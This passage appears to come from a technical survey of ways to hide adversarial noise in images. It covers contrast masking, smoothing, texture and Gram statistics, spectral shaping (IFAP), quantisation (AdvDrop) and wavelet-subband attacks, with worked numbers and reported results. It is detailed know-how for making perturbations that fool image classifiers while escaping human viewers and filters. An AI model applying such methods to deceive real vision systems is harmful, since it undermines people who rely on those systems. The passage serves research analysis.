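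Croce and Hein's rule forbids the change, because the pixels above and below are identical and the vertical deviation is zero. In their example, changes along such an edge are easy to see, even though the new colours resemble those nearby. But the rule works only for edges along the rows or columns of pixels. On a diagonal edge, brightness varies in both directions, so the limit rises from zero to about 43 levels. Rotating the photograph by 45 degrees would therefore change where the attack may add noise.

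| Pixel | SD in its 3-by-3 square | Cost of a 4-level change under the 2018 formula | Largest change under Croce and Hein's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-grey wall | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Mid-grey gravel | 20 | 0.2 | 14 |
| Sky beside an upright edge | 72 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Sky beside a diagonal edge | 72 | 0.06 | 43 |

The last column assumes a κ of 0.4 and, for the wall and gravel, equal variation in both directions.

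Bassett and Graves (2020), in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, instead allow larger changes at edges. They use an edge detector to give each pixel a weight from 0 to 1, then multiply the pixel's budget by that weight. The upright roof edge, where Croce and Hein allow no change, gets nearly the full budget. Liu and colleagues tried this attack on a photograph of water and saw marks in the sky near the waterline. They also saw marks there from two attacks that ignore edges, so this one picture is weak evidence about the effect of edge weighting.

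Research on just-noticeable differences supports Croce and Hein's caution. In *Enhanced Just Noticeable Difference (JND) estimation with image decomposition* (2010), Liu, Lin and colleagues state that distortions are easier to notice on edges than in textured regions. In a second paper, *Just noticeable difference for images with decomposition model* (2010), they split an image into a cartoon-like part with sharp edges and a textured part, and estimate masking separately for each. The 2018 attack paper cites this second paper to support its formula, but the formula does not distinguish edges from texture.

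Wu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Just Noticeable Difference Model for Images with Pattern Complexity*, explain the difference by how predictable a pattern is. Viewers pick up the simple rule behind an edge or a set of parallel bars, and then notice departures from it. The model counts the distinct directions of brightness change in a 3-by-3 region, sorting them into 12-degree steps. For a brightness gradient of 40, it gives a masking allowance of about 7 grey levels for a region with two directions and about 15 for one with six. A straight edge therefore hides less than half as much noise as irregular texture of the same contrast.

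The same reasoning counts against regular textures such as window blinds or brickwork. In *A Survey of Visual Just Noticeable Difference Estimation*, Wu, Shi and Lin (2019) compare slanted bars with a field of random noise, which masks more despite its lower contrast. They report that models based on contrast alone set the threshold too high at edges and too low in texture. One older remedy runs an edge detector and allows less noise wherever it finds an edge, the reverse of what Bassett and Graves do.

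### Making the noise as smooth as the image

Local contrast can also control how the perturbation varies from one pixel to the next. In *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) let the perturbation change abruptly only where the image does, so it can make a whole wall slightly brighter but can't add speckles.

Their method links neighbouring pixels and gives each link a weight w, which is high if the two pixels have similar colours and low if an edge separates them. It then takes a raw perturbation z and finds the smoothed perturbation r that minimises

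(α/2) · Σ wᵢⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ)² + (1 − α) · Σ (rᵢ − zᵢ)²

The first sum penalizes differences between linked pixels, and the second keeps r close to z. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two sums. The full version also adjusts for the total weight of each pixel's links.

For example, a row of four pixels might have brightness 50, 50, 200 and 200, with a weight of 1 within each matching pair, a weight of 0 across the edge, and α = 0.95. A raw perturbation of +4, 0, 0, −4 then becomes roughly +2, +2, −2, −2. Each side shifts evenly, so the perturbation jumps only at the edge in the image. A speckle of +4, −4 within one pair shrinks to about +0.1, −0.1. This method handles the roof against the sky better than a penalty based on SD, because the noise follows the edge without roughening the sky beside it.

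The researchers put this smoothing inside the Carlini-Wagner attack, so that every perturbation it tries is already smooth. On ImageNet photographs, the smoothed attack fooled Inception v3 99% of the time with an average L_2 norm of 3.00. The original attack had the same success rate with an average norm of 4.91. This surprised the researchers, because an extra constraint should make the attack harder. Their other results suggest that the original attack's perturbations were much larger than necessary. A plain version of PGD succeeded every time with an average norm of 1.80. Adding smoothing to PGD in a rougher way raised the norm to 2.10 and cut the success rate to 96%.

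To check visibility, Zhang and colleagues built a magnifier that needs only the altered picture. It subtracts the local average from each pixel and divides the result by a mixture of the local and overall standard deviations, which makes faint speckles on a plain background stand out. In their example, it revealed the perturbations of several common attacks but not those of their own attack. The magnifier is a good test for speckle but a weaker one for a broad, gentle shift in brightness, because the subtraction removes most of the shift. Someone comparing the picture with the original might notice it.

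The method has trouble with images that allow little variation in the noise. One of its largest perturbations was for a striped picture. Each stripe was flat, so the noise had to be nearly constant along it, and the attack could make few independent changes.

### Recent uses

Attackers still use local contrast, usually combined with other methods. *Local Texture Complexity Guided Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses it to guide changes to an image's frequency components, partly to avoid the heavy computation of earlier frequency-based attacks.

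*IAP* applies the 2018 ranking to whole regions. It has to choose where in a photograph to put a square patch, typically 84 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. For each possible position, it adds up

J / Sen, with Sen = 1 / (σ + λ)

over the pixels in the square. Here σ is Croce and Hein's measure, averaged over the colour channels. J comes from Grad-CAM, a method that estimates how much each part of an image contributes to the classifier's answer. The highest total marks a place that matters to the classifier and has enough variation to hide a change.

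The attack also uses local contrast in two other places. It penalizes the 2018 distance within the patch, and it makes each step larger where σ is high. The step is also proportional to the pixel's current value and uses the same average gradient for red, green and blue, which helps to preserve the colour. The step rule seems to be the main reason the patch is hard to see. Replacing it with Adam, a standard optimiser, raised the success rate slightly but made the patch much more visible.

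On four ImageNet networks, at least 99% of the patches made the classifier output "toaster". With ResNet-50, the patch area had an LPIPS score of 0.12, against 0.24 for a PGD patch with a budget of 16/255. On another network, the attack's success rate fell from 99.4% with patches covering 14% of the picture to 72.2% with patches covering 2%. Because the attack ignores a pixel's immediate surroundings when updating it, some pixels can end up unnaturally bright or dark, a weakness it shares with the 2018 formula.

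Zhang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Defending Deepfake via Texture Feature Perturbation*, use texture to protect portraits with noise meant to spoil the output of programs that edit facial attributes such as hair colour or expression. To find texture, they compare each pixel with eight neighbours, recording a 1 for each neighbour that is at least as bright and a 0 for each that is darker. The eight digits form a local binary pattern, which captures the arrangement of light and dark but not the strength of the contrast, since a neighbour one level darker gives the same 0 as one 100 levels darker. The method therefore smooths away weak noise first. It also uses Grad-CAM to concentrate the perturbation on textures that matter to a neural network.

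On a set of celebrity portraits, the noise visibly disrupted an average of 81.8% of edits across five editing programs, by the paper's numerical criterion. Rates for individual programs ranged from 51.2% to 100%, and the next-best method averaged 39.2%. The protected portraits also had the best image quality scores, with a PSNR of 39.9 decibels and an LPIPS of 0.025. Without the part of the method that directs noise to important textures, the noise spread into smooth skin and background, PSNR fell to 37.6 and LPIPS rose to 0.045. Better placement probably explains some of that difference, but the lower PSNR means the noise had also become stronger. These scores are all computed and may not reliably reflect how a face looks to people.

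### An eye in a portrait

Local contrast does not account for where people look. In a portrait, an eye has lashes, a dark pupil and bright reflections, so its SD might be 40 grey levels where the cheek's is 2. Under the 2018 formula, a 4-level change then has a penalty of 0.1 in the eye and 2 on the cheek, so the noise goes into the eye. The penalty would be the same on a gravel path behind the sitter with an SD of 40, although viewers tend to look at the eyes and few will study the path.

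Masking still works in the eye, but the visibility of noise also depends on where people look. *Learning to Observe* (2019), a study of how people detect altered images, notes that sensitivity depends on visual attention, particularly when a distortion is confined to a small area. People see fine patterns less well away from the centre of gaze, which helps hide noise on the path but not in the eye. Even a small change to the outline of the pupil could also alter the expression.

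An attacker could multiply each pixel's sensitivity by an estimate of how likely people are to look at it. If viewers were thirty times as likely to look at the eye as at the cheek, a 4-level change would carry a penalty of 3 in the eye and 2 on the cheek. The recent methods tend to have the opposite effect, because they favour changes in regions that matter to a neural network. *IAP* acknowledges that people are also highly sensitive to changes in these regions, but argues that a vulnerable spot may need a smaller change.

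## Matching the noise to the image's texture statistics

The standard deviation of a few pixels measures the strength of a texture but indicates very little about its pattern. Sand, corduroy and a checkerboard can all have the same standard deviation. A fuller description also includes how the brightness at one point relates to the brightness nearby, and a few attacks use such descriptions to shape the noise itself.

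### Texture as a set of averages

The three rows below have the same standard deviation. Each entry is +1 for a pixel lighter than average and −1 for a darker one, and the last pixel counts as a neighbour of the first.

| Row of pixels | SD | Average product of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| +1 −1 +1 −1 +1 −1 +1 −1 | 1 | −1 |
| +1 +1 −1 −1 +1 +1 −1 −1 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 +1 +1 +1 −1 −1 −1 −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

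The average product of neighbouring pixel values, a simple correlation, differs between them. It is a texture statistic, a number that summarises a pattern without specifying each pixel. Shifting a row by one pixel changes some or all of its entries but not this average.

The vision scientist Bela Julesz proposed in 1962 that people cannot tell two textures apart at a glance if a certain set of image statistics is the same for both. Julesz and co-workers later suggested that matching the statistics of pairs of pixels was enough. In 1978 they disproved this by constructing textures that had identical statistics for pairs, and even for triples, but looked different. Researchers kept the general idea and looked for other statistics.

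Portilla and Simoncelli (2000) built one of the best-known sets of texture statistics in *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*. Their model uses filters similar to those of a wavelet transform to split a grey image into four scales with four orientations at each, plus the finest detail and a coarse remainder. It then reduces the texture to 710 numbers in four groups.

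| Group | Numbers | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of brightness, in the image and in blurred copies | 17 | The mix of light and dark is wrong |
| Correlations between nearby points in the blurred copies | 125 | Repeating and long-range patterns break up |
| Correlations between the strengths of filter outputs | 472 | High-contrast spots no longer line up into edges |
| Relative phase of filter outputs at neighbouring scales | 96 | Shadows lose their structure and surfaces look flat |

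The largest group ignores the sign of each filter output, because signs can hide a relationship between filters. Suppose one filter gives +3, −3, 0 and 0 at four points and another gives +2, +2, 0 and 0. Their products are 6, −6, 0 and 0, which average zero. Without the signs, the products average 3, because both filters respond at the same two points.

To test the model, Portilla and Simoncelli measured the 710 statistics in a sample texture, then adjusted random noise for about 50 rounds until its statistics matched. They compared the two images by eye. A visible mismatch is strong evidence that the set lacks a needed statistic, while a good match is evidence only for that texture. They used this test to choose the statistics, starting with correlations and adding other statistics to fix the worst failures. Removing any group made at least some textures look wrong.

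A grey image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 values, or about 92 for each statistic in the texture model, so a vast range of images can share the same statistics. An attacker might therefore be able to make large changes to the pixels of a gravel path and still leave it looking like gravel.

### Gram matrices

Neural networks offer another set of statistics. Each layer of an image network produces a stack of feature maps, or channels, which record how strongly a particular pattern is present at each position. For every pair of channels, a Gram matrix multiplies their responses position by position and adds up the products:

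Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ fᵢ(p) · fⱼ(p)

Here fᵢ(p) is the response of channel i at position p. For example, a layer might have four positions and two channels, one for vertical lines and one for horizontal lines.

| Pattern | Vertical channel | Horizontal channel | G₁₁ | G₁₂ | G₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

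Patterns A and B have the same Gram matrix, although every line has moved. Pattern C has the same amount of each kind of line, but the vertical and horizontal lines now occur in the same places, as in a grid, and G₁₂ (which always equals G₂₁) rises from 0 to 4. The matrix therefore records which features occur together but not where.

### Placing, imitating and importing texture

Papers on adversarial images use "texture" for several different aims. In a photograph of a gravel path under a plain sky, an attacker could:

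- place the noise in texture, by confining it to the gravel, whatever its pattern
- make the noise resemble the image's own texture, for instance by giving it the gravel's mix of fine and coarse detail
- import texture from another image, such as the ridges of a seashell.

Penalties based on local contrast control where the noise goes. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) also does this, by dividing the image into small blocks and using a just-noticeable-difference model to limit how much the frequencies in each block may change. The masking experiments support controlling placement most directly, because they measured how well one pattern hides another in the same position. They don't directly support adding gravel-like noise to the sky. Imported texture may not need hiding, though, if viewers accept it as part of the scene.

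### Importing texture from another image

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, developed an attack of this last type, called tAdv. It alters the pixels of a picture to reduce

α · (texture loss) + β · (label loss)

The label loss is small when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label a high score. The texture loss compares the Gram matrices of the altered picture with those of a second image, the texture source. It adds up the squared differences between their entries and divides by the square of the number of channels. If the picture has pattern A from the table and the source has pattern C, two entries each differ by 4, so the loss is (16 + 16) / 4 = 8. The full formula also divides by the spread of the entries in the picture's own Gram matrix, to limit how far the picture changes.

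tAdv's matrices pair channels from neighbouring layers of VGG19, an image network, after enlarging the coarser layer to fit the finer one. Bhattad and colleagues found that this produced more natural-looking images than pairing channels within a single layer did.

The choice of source image also made a large difference. Random images left clearly visible marks, and random images from the target class worked better. The best source was the target-class image whose features were closest to those of the original picture. To have a lighthouse classified as a nautilus, the attack therefore uses the nautilus photograph most like the lighthouse, so that less texture has to change.

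The attack does not limit the size of the perturbation and stops after 14 optimisation steps, or after up to three rounds of 14. With one round and the closest source, it produced the chosen label for 98.0% of images on ResNet-50 and at least 99.5% on two other networks. The average L_infinity norm on ResNet-50 was 0.198, or about 50/255, which is about six times the usual limit of 8/255.

Online workers saw each altered picture beside its original for three seconds and chose the one that looked real. They picked the altered picture 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. Bhattad and colleagues reasonably conclude that viewers had difficulty, but the study collected at least 6,000 judgments per attack, so the difference from 50% is probably not due to chance. When two ordinary attacks with much smaller perturbations were used on the same pictures, viewers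 picked the altered version about 50% of the time.

For comparison, the researchers enlarged the perturbations of one of those attacks, a many-step relative of FGSM, to an L_infinity norm of 0.21, and its score fell to 35.5%. The drop suggests that structured noise is less objectionable than speckle of the same size, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit of structure because the enlarged perturbations had nearly three times the L_2 norm of tAdv's.

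The researchers also tested the attack with β set to zero, which removes the classifier's label from the calculation. With α at 250, the attack then produced the target label for only 25% of images. With α at 500, it did so for 99.6%, apparently because the borrowed texture alone was enough. The second figure is less certain because the published results for β = 0 and β = 0.0001 are identical to two decimal places at three of the four settings of α. This could mean that such a small β had no effect or that someone copied a row by mistake.

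### Imitating the image's own spectrum

Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP), an attack from December 2025, is designed to make the noise resemble the image it is added to. It uses the classifier's gradients to compute a perturbation, then reshapes the perturbation's frequencies to follow those of the image. Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published the method in IEEE Access, and Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) describes it.

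The reshaping takes place in the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. For a row of N pixels x(0) to x(N−1), the strength of wave k is

X(k) = c(k) · Σₙ x(n) · cos( π(2n + 1)k / 2N )

where c(k) is a scaling constant. X(0) reflects the average brightness, and higher values of k stand for finer waves. In two dimensions, as *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) sets out, each wave is the product of a vertical and a horizontal cosine. The transform is reversible, so an attacker can alter the strengths and convert the result back into pixels.

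Most of a photograph's energy is in coarse, low-frequency waves. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) notes that strength falls with frequency roughly as a power law, and therefore measures an attack's effect on each frequency as a percentage. A change of 1 is 0.1% of a coarse wave of strength 1,000 but 50% of a fine wave of strength 2. *MANI-Pure* (2025) found that common attacks instead concentrate their perturbations at high frequencies, where the altered images show irregular peaks. According to Doshisha University, this mismatch is why such noise can look grainy and why filters can detect it even when it is faint.

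IFAP corrects the mismatch with a spectral envelope, which describes how strong the image is at each frequency. It derives a separate envelope from each image and applies it across the whole spectrum. According to the university, earlier frequency-based attacks altered only certain bands or used the same mask for every image.

In a simplified version with three frequencies, the reshaped noise keeps the signs of the gradient noise but takes its strengths from the envelope, scaled down to 5%.

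| | Coarse | Medium | Fine | Cosine similarity to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image envelope | 100 | 20 | 4 | |
| Gradient noise | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Reshaped noise | 5 | −1 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Coarse noise only | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

The last column illustrates the kind of score that Yoshida and Okuda introduced, Frequency Cosine Similarity (Freq_Cossim), which measures how well the shape of the noise's spectrum matches the image's. Cosine similarity multiplies two lists of strengths entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the Euclidean lengths of both lists. For the gradient noise, ignoring signs, the score is (100 + 40 + 12) / (102.1 × 3.74), or 0.40.

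The score depends almost entirely on the coarsest waves when it is calculated from raw strengths like these. Noise with no medium or fine detail still gets 0.98. Using logarithms of the strengths would give fine detail more weight. In either case, an attack designed to match the spectrum has an advantage, so a high score mainly shows that the constraint worked. Ordinary cosine similarity also doesn't measure visibility, since making the noise ten times stronger doesn't change the score.

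Yoshida and Okuda tested IFAP on images of house numbers, general objects, and textures such as terrain and fabric. The university reports that IFAP's images were significantly closer to the originals in structure and texture than those from existing attacks, that they fooled a wide range of networks, and that their noise was harder to remove by compression or blurring. It gives no figures and does not name the other attacks, so the size of the improvement is unclear. It also says the noise looks more natural, but describes only computed measures and no tests with human viewers.

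Reshaped noise may not always be harder to see. Giving noise a photograph's spectrum makes the noise coarser, and Watson's group found coarse noise much easier to see on a plain background. The change may still help on gravel, because a pattern masks noise best when their scales match, but it makes the noise more conspicuous in the smooth sky above.

### The right spectrum in the wrong place

A spectral envelope gives the amount of each wave in an image and no information about where the detail lies. The following row of eight pixels, written as differences from the average, has texture on the left and a plain area on the right:

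+1, −1, +1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0

Its mirror image is

0, 0, 0, 0, −1, +1, −1, +1

Suppose one half of a row of pixels is textured and the other half is plain. Mirroring the row reverses the sign of every odd-numbered wave in its cosine transform and changes nothing else, so the row and its mirror image have exactly the same strength at every frequency. If an attacker adds a faint copy of the mirrored row to the original, the noise matches the image's spectrum perfectly but falls entirely on the plain half.

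The same thing happens with a whole photograph. An attacker could turn the picture of the gravel path upside down, reduce it to a fifth of its contrast, and add it to the original. The noise would have a perfect Freq_Cossim score of 1, but gravel with an SD of 20 grey levels would leave a faint pattern with an SD of 4 across the sky. Real attacks compute their noise from gradients and are unlikely to produce a flipped copy of the image, but a constraint on the global spectrum still doesn't keep their noise off the sky.

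Dividing the picture into blocks removes most of the problem. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* splits a 224-by-224 image into 784 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and gives each its own 64 frequencies, so the block's number records the location. A block of plain sky has almost no strength except in its average brightness, so an envelope fitted to it would allow almost no detail. The attacker would need a separate limit for the average, since shifting it freely would turn the sky into a patchwork of squares. In a block on the horizon, noise matched to the gravel would still spread over the few pixels of sky. The university's description of IFAP does not specify whether its transform covers blocks or the whole image.

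### A matching texture is a weaker condition than a matching picture

Even when the whole image is gravel, a matching spectrum only partly describes the texture. For example, noise with the spectrum of a brick wall can have the right amount of variation at each scale without containing any brick shapes. The spectrum carries roughly the same information as the correlations between nearby points, which account for 125 of the 710 numbers in the Portilla-Simoncelli model.

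Matching a richer set of statistics would not guarantee that the texture is preserved either, because the viewer sees the sum of image and noise. Patterns A and B have identical Gram matrices. If their responses add, A plus B gives 2, 2, 2, 2 in the vertical channel and 1, 1, 1, 1 in the horizontal one, and G₁₂ rises from 0 to 8. Adding B at a tenth of its strength still raises G₁₂ to 0.8. Laying one herringbone over another produces a tangle for the same reason. To preserve a texture, an attack has to constrain the statistics of the altered image, but IFAP's similarity score applies to the noise. The Gram loss in tAdv does apply to the altered image, but it pulls the statistics towards those of a different picture.

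An attack that kept the altered image's own statistics fixed would still depend on a theory of which statistics people use to tell textures apart. Julesz's group first trusted pair statistics, but textures that look plainly different can have the same pair statistics. Portilla and Simoncelli's set is much better, but they tested it by informal comparison on grey images of fairly uniform textures. Averages over a whole photograph with sky, gravel and a face describe none of those parts well. An attacker would have to divide the picture into regions first, and small regions give less reliable averages.

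Looking like the same texture is also a looser standard than looking like the same picture. Two patches of one gravel path, each with an SD of 20 grey levels, typically differ by about 28 levels at a given pixel. A viewer will accept either patch alone as gravel, but will see every stone move when flicking between them. Very large perturbations could therefore be acceptable if they match the texture's statistics and nobody has the original, but not if a viewer can compare the two.

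Preserving the texture may also weaken the attack. In tAdv, changing the Gram matrices seems to have been enough to change the label without the label loss. To the extent that a classifier relies on these texture statistics, an attack that holds them fixed cannot use one of the most effective ways of fooling it.

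## Constraining noise in wavelet coefficients

A wavelet transform represents a picture as numbers called coefficients, each of which measures detail of one scale and orientation in one small area. Unlike a spectrum, it therefore records where the detail lies. An attacker can change only the coefficients for the finest detail, which people see poorly.

### The Haar transform

The simplest wavelet transform, the Haar transform, works on blocks of two by two pixels. If the top row of a block is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the transform replaces the four pixels with four coefficients:

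LL = (a + b + c + d) / 2

LH = (a − b + c − d) / 2

HL = (a + b − c − d) / 2

HH = (a − b − c + d) / 2

LL is twice the block's average brightness. LH compares the left column with the right, HL compares the top row with the bottom, and HH compares the two diagonals. Some papers swap the names LH and HL. The transform loses no information, because applying the same sums to the coefficients recovers the pixels. For example, a = (LL + LH + HL + HH) / 2 and b = (LL − LH + HL − HH) / 2.

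The LL coefficients of all the blocks form a half-size copy of the picture. The LH, HL and HH coefficients form three more sets of the same size, which hold the detail. Each of the four sets is called a subband.

A flat block of 100s has an LL of 200 and zeros for the rest. An attacker might add 4 to one of its coefficients:

| Change | New pixels (a, b, c, d) | L_2 | L_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
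| Add 4 to HH | 102, 98, 98, 102 | 4 | 2 |
| Add 4 to LL | 102, 102, 102, 102 | 4 | 2 |

The two perturbations are the same size by either norm. If each is repeated across a whole sky, the first makes a one-pixel checkerboard and the second makes the sky slightly brighter. If the attacker varies the amounts randomly from block to block, the second is much easier to see. The formula from Watson's group puts the visibility threshold on plain grey, viewed from 51 centimetres, at about 21 grey levels in the finest diagonal subband and about 4 in the coarse version.

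A perturbation has the same L_2 norm whether calculated from the pixels or from the Haar coefficients. More generally, Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues (2025) point out in *T-MLA* that adding noise to wavelet coefficients is equivalent to adding some other noise to the pixels. Working with wavelets therefore constrains the noise only if the attacker limits which coefficients to change and by how much.

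The transform can also split the LL subband in the same way, and then split the new LL subband again. A photograph of 768 by 512 pixels gives coarse versions of 384 by 256, 192 by 128 and 96 by 64. A second-level coefficient covers a 4-by-4 pixel square of the picture, and a third-level coefficient covers an 8-by-8 square.

### Waves, blocks and wavelets

A row of eight pixels with texture in only one half has the same spectrum as its mirror image but different wavelet coefficients. The Haar transform takes the row's pixels in pairs, and each detail coefficient is the difference between the two pixels in a pair, divided by √2.

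| | Pixels | Detail coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Original row | +1, −1, +1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.41, 1.41, 0, 0 |
| Mirror image | 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, +1, −1, +1 | 0, 0, −1.41, −1.41 |

The Haar coefficients differ between the rows because the first two correspond to the left half of each row and the last two to the right half.

In a Fourier or cosine transform of a whole image, each coefficient sets the strength of a wave that spans the image, so changing one coefficient alters pixels everywhere. JPEG compression applies the cosine transform separately to 8-by-8 pixel blocks, so each coefficient affects only 64 pixels. A Haar wavelet coefficient at the finest level affects only four pixels.

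*AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack modelled on JPEG compression. Most attacks add a pattern to the picture, but this one removes detail that the classifier needs. It applies the cosine transform to each 8-by-8 block, rounds the strength of each frequency to the nearest multiple of an entry q in a table, and converts the result back into pixels. If q is 20, a strength of 47 becomes 40 and a strength of 9 becomes 0.

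The entries start at 1, which leaves the picture almost unchanged. At each step, the attack moves every entry up or down by 1, according to the sign of the gradient of its loss. Rounding is a step function and has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces it with a smooth curve that gradually approaches the steps. A limit ε on how far each entry may move from 1 replaces the usual perturbation budget. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack changed ResNet-50's label 98.55% of the time with ε at 20 and every time with ε at 100. When it aimed for a particular wrong label, it succeeded 97.20% of the time with ε at 20 and 99.95% with ε at 100.

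Rounding to the nearest multiple of q can strengthen details as well as weaken them. With q at 20, for example, a strength of 12 becomes 20. But rounding has one clear advantage over added noise in smooth areas. Any strength below half of q becomes zero, so a faintly grainy sky can only get smoother.

The drawback is that rounding can make the block averages too coarse. The number that stores an 8-by-8 block's average brightness is eight times that average, so if its table entry rises to 101, the average can take only values about 12.6 grey levels apart. A sky that brightens gradually could then turn into visible squares. Takahashi, Kimura and colleagues object to this kind of block-like noise in *A Method for Adversarial Example Generation Using Wavelet Transformation*. They instead perturb the fine wavelet detail, without rounding. They report a PSNR of about 43 decibels, against about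 32 for the earlier method, and a success rate about 9% better.

Wavelets don't always remove the problem. A third-level Haar coefficient also covers an 8-by-8 pixel square with sharp borders, so changing it can leave the same kind of mark. At the finest level, the squares are only two pixels wide. Other wavelets overlap their neighbours and fade out gradually, which avoids sharp borders but makes it harder to confine a change to a small area.

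### Where ordinary attacks put their noise

Even without a wavelet constraint, attacks tend to disturb the detail subbands. *Trans-defense* (2025), which trains a network to clean attacked images, compared the wavelet coefficients of attacked and clean datasets and found most of the perturbation in the detail subbands, with LL relatively unaffected. The paper rejects deleting the detail subbands as a defense because classifiers also use them to label clean images correctly.

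Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, examined images altered by FGSM and PGD with wavelet packets, which split the detail subbands again as well as the coarse one. After one split, the perturbation was mainly in the detail half. After three splits, it was strongest in the detail that remained once the first two had removed the finest patterns.

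Their measure complicates this result. They calculated the cosine similarity between the original and altered coefficients in each band and treated a low value as a sign of heavy perturbation. Suppose unrelated noise of strength 5 is added to two bands, where the picture has strengths of 100 and 5. The similarities are 0.999 and 0.71, although both bands contain the same amount of noise. Similarity is therefore low where the noise is large compared with the picture. Photographs are weak in fine detail, so the fine-detail bands can have low similarity even when they contain no more noise than the others.

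The researchers then built an attack on three of the eight bands, the coarsest and two bands of detail. Without using gradients, it changes a few random coefficients at a time and keeps the change if the correct label's score drops. Its success rate averaged 99% across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet. Because the coarsest band holds the picture's overall brightness and structure, this result is not evidence that changing fine detail alone is enough.

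### Taking steps in chosen subbands

WaveTransform, the 2020 attack by Anshumaan et al., gives more direct evidence because it attacks one subband at a time. It begins by adding random noise to the pixels and then repeats five steps:

1. Split the altered picture into subbands.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the coefficients in the chosen subbands.
3. Move each of those coefficients by 0.05 in the direction that raises the loss.
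4. Convert all the subbands back into pixels.
5. Clip each pixel to within 8/255 of its original value.

For example, suppose the gradient for the four pixels of a block is 0.5, −0.1, −0.3 and 0.1. The Haar formulas apply to gradients too, so the gradient for HH is (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. It is positive, so an attack on HH adds 0.05 to that coefficient. On a scale of 0 to 1, the pixels then change by +0.025, −0.025, −0.025 and +0.025, or about 6.4 grey levels each. A second step in the same direction would increase the size of each change to about 12.8 grey levels, and clipping would reduce it to 8.

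The network that Anshumaan et al. attacked on CIFAR-10 classified 94.38% of untouched pictures correctly. Its accuracy after each attack was as follows:

| Subbands attacked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.38% |
| HH only | 13.77% |
| LL only | 3.11% |
| All four | 0.16% |

The attack on HH supports the argument for texture, because it altered the subband that people see least well and the network still mislabelled most of the pictures. But the attack on LL was more effective at the same pixel budget, so the finest detail was not the network's weakest point. The LL subband is also only relatively coarse for these pictures, which are 32 pixels wide. It still has 16 values in each row, enough for quite fine patterns. The attack on all four subbands is close to ordinary PGD, because together the subbands can produce any pixel perturbation.

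The linear calculation that gave FGSM a shift of 84 on Inception v3 suggests why an attack on HH is weaker but still has some effect. The attack can move every pixel by the full budget, but the four pixels in a block have to move in a fixed pattern or its reverse. If the network's weights are equal in size and random in sign, the better of these two options achieves on average three eighths of the shift that would be possible if each pixel could move independently, so the shift falls from 84 to about 32. This is a smaller reduction than the one from confining the noise to the most textured quarter of the pixels, which cut the shift to 21.

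To restore the full shift, the attacker would have to raise the change to each pixel from 8 to about 21 grey levels, which is almost exactly the visibility threshold for the finest diagonal noise on plain grey at 51 centimetres. By this rough estimate, HH noise as strong as ordinary FGSM would be on the edge of visibility at normal viewing distance and obvious at 200% zoom. Real attacks on undefended networks usually need much smaller changes.

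### How noise gets into the other subbands

The labels "HH only" and "LL only" describe the coefficients that WaveTransform updates but, for two reasons, not strictly the noise it produces.

The first is the random start. If it raises the top-left pixel of a block by 8 levels and leaves the other three unchanged, the Haar formulas give a change of 4 in each of LL, LH, HL and HH. The attack then adjusts HH, but no step is designed to remove the change to LL.

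The second reason is clipping. For example, if an attack on all three detail subbands starts from the original image and its first step adds 0.05 to each of LH, HL and HH, the three changes add up at the top-left pixel and partly cancel at the others.

| | Pixel changes, in grey levels | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before clipping | +19.1, −6.4, −6.4, −6.4 | 0 |
| After clipping to 8 | +8, −6.4, −6.4, −6.4 | −2.8 |

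The block has become darker even though the attack did not modify LL directly. With the Haar transform, an attack on HH alone avoids this because all four pixels change by the same magnitude and reach the limit together. A nearly white block can still darken, however, because no pixel can exceed 255. If its pixels are at 253, a planned change of +6, −6, −6, +6 becomes +2, −6, −6, +2, and the block darkens by 2 levels on average.

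The leak probably doesn't undermine the accuracy figures much, because the leaked noise is largely random, and random noise of this size has little effect on a classifier. The leak matters more for invisibility, since noise in LL is visible at a much lower strength than noise in HH.

An attacker can avoid most of the leakage by scaling down a block's whole perturbation until it fits the budget, instead of clipping each pixel separately. Scaling keeps the proportions between the subbands. In the table's example, multiplying by 8/19.1 gives +8, −2.7, −2.7, −2.7, which average zero, but the noise is weaker.

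Xiang, Liu and Zheng (2021) take a stricter approach in *Improving Visual Quality of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Wavelet-VAE*. They pass the original LL subband straight to the inverse transform, so the attack can't alter it. A neural network compresses the detail subbands into a shorter code and reconstructs them from it. The attack changes the code in small gradient steps, within a limit of 0.3 per entry, until the reconstructed detail fools the classifier.

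On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this attack fooled VGG19, ResNet-152, DenseNet-201 and Inception v3 between 98.4% and 99.9% of the time. Its success rate on Inception-ResNet v2 was 91.0%, compared with 96.0% for PGD. Changing the detail subbands is therefore usually enough to fool ordinary classifiers. However, the limit applies to the code, not the pixels, so the attack can change the detail more than a budget of 8/255 would allow.

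### Penalizing changes to the coarse version

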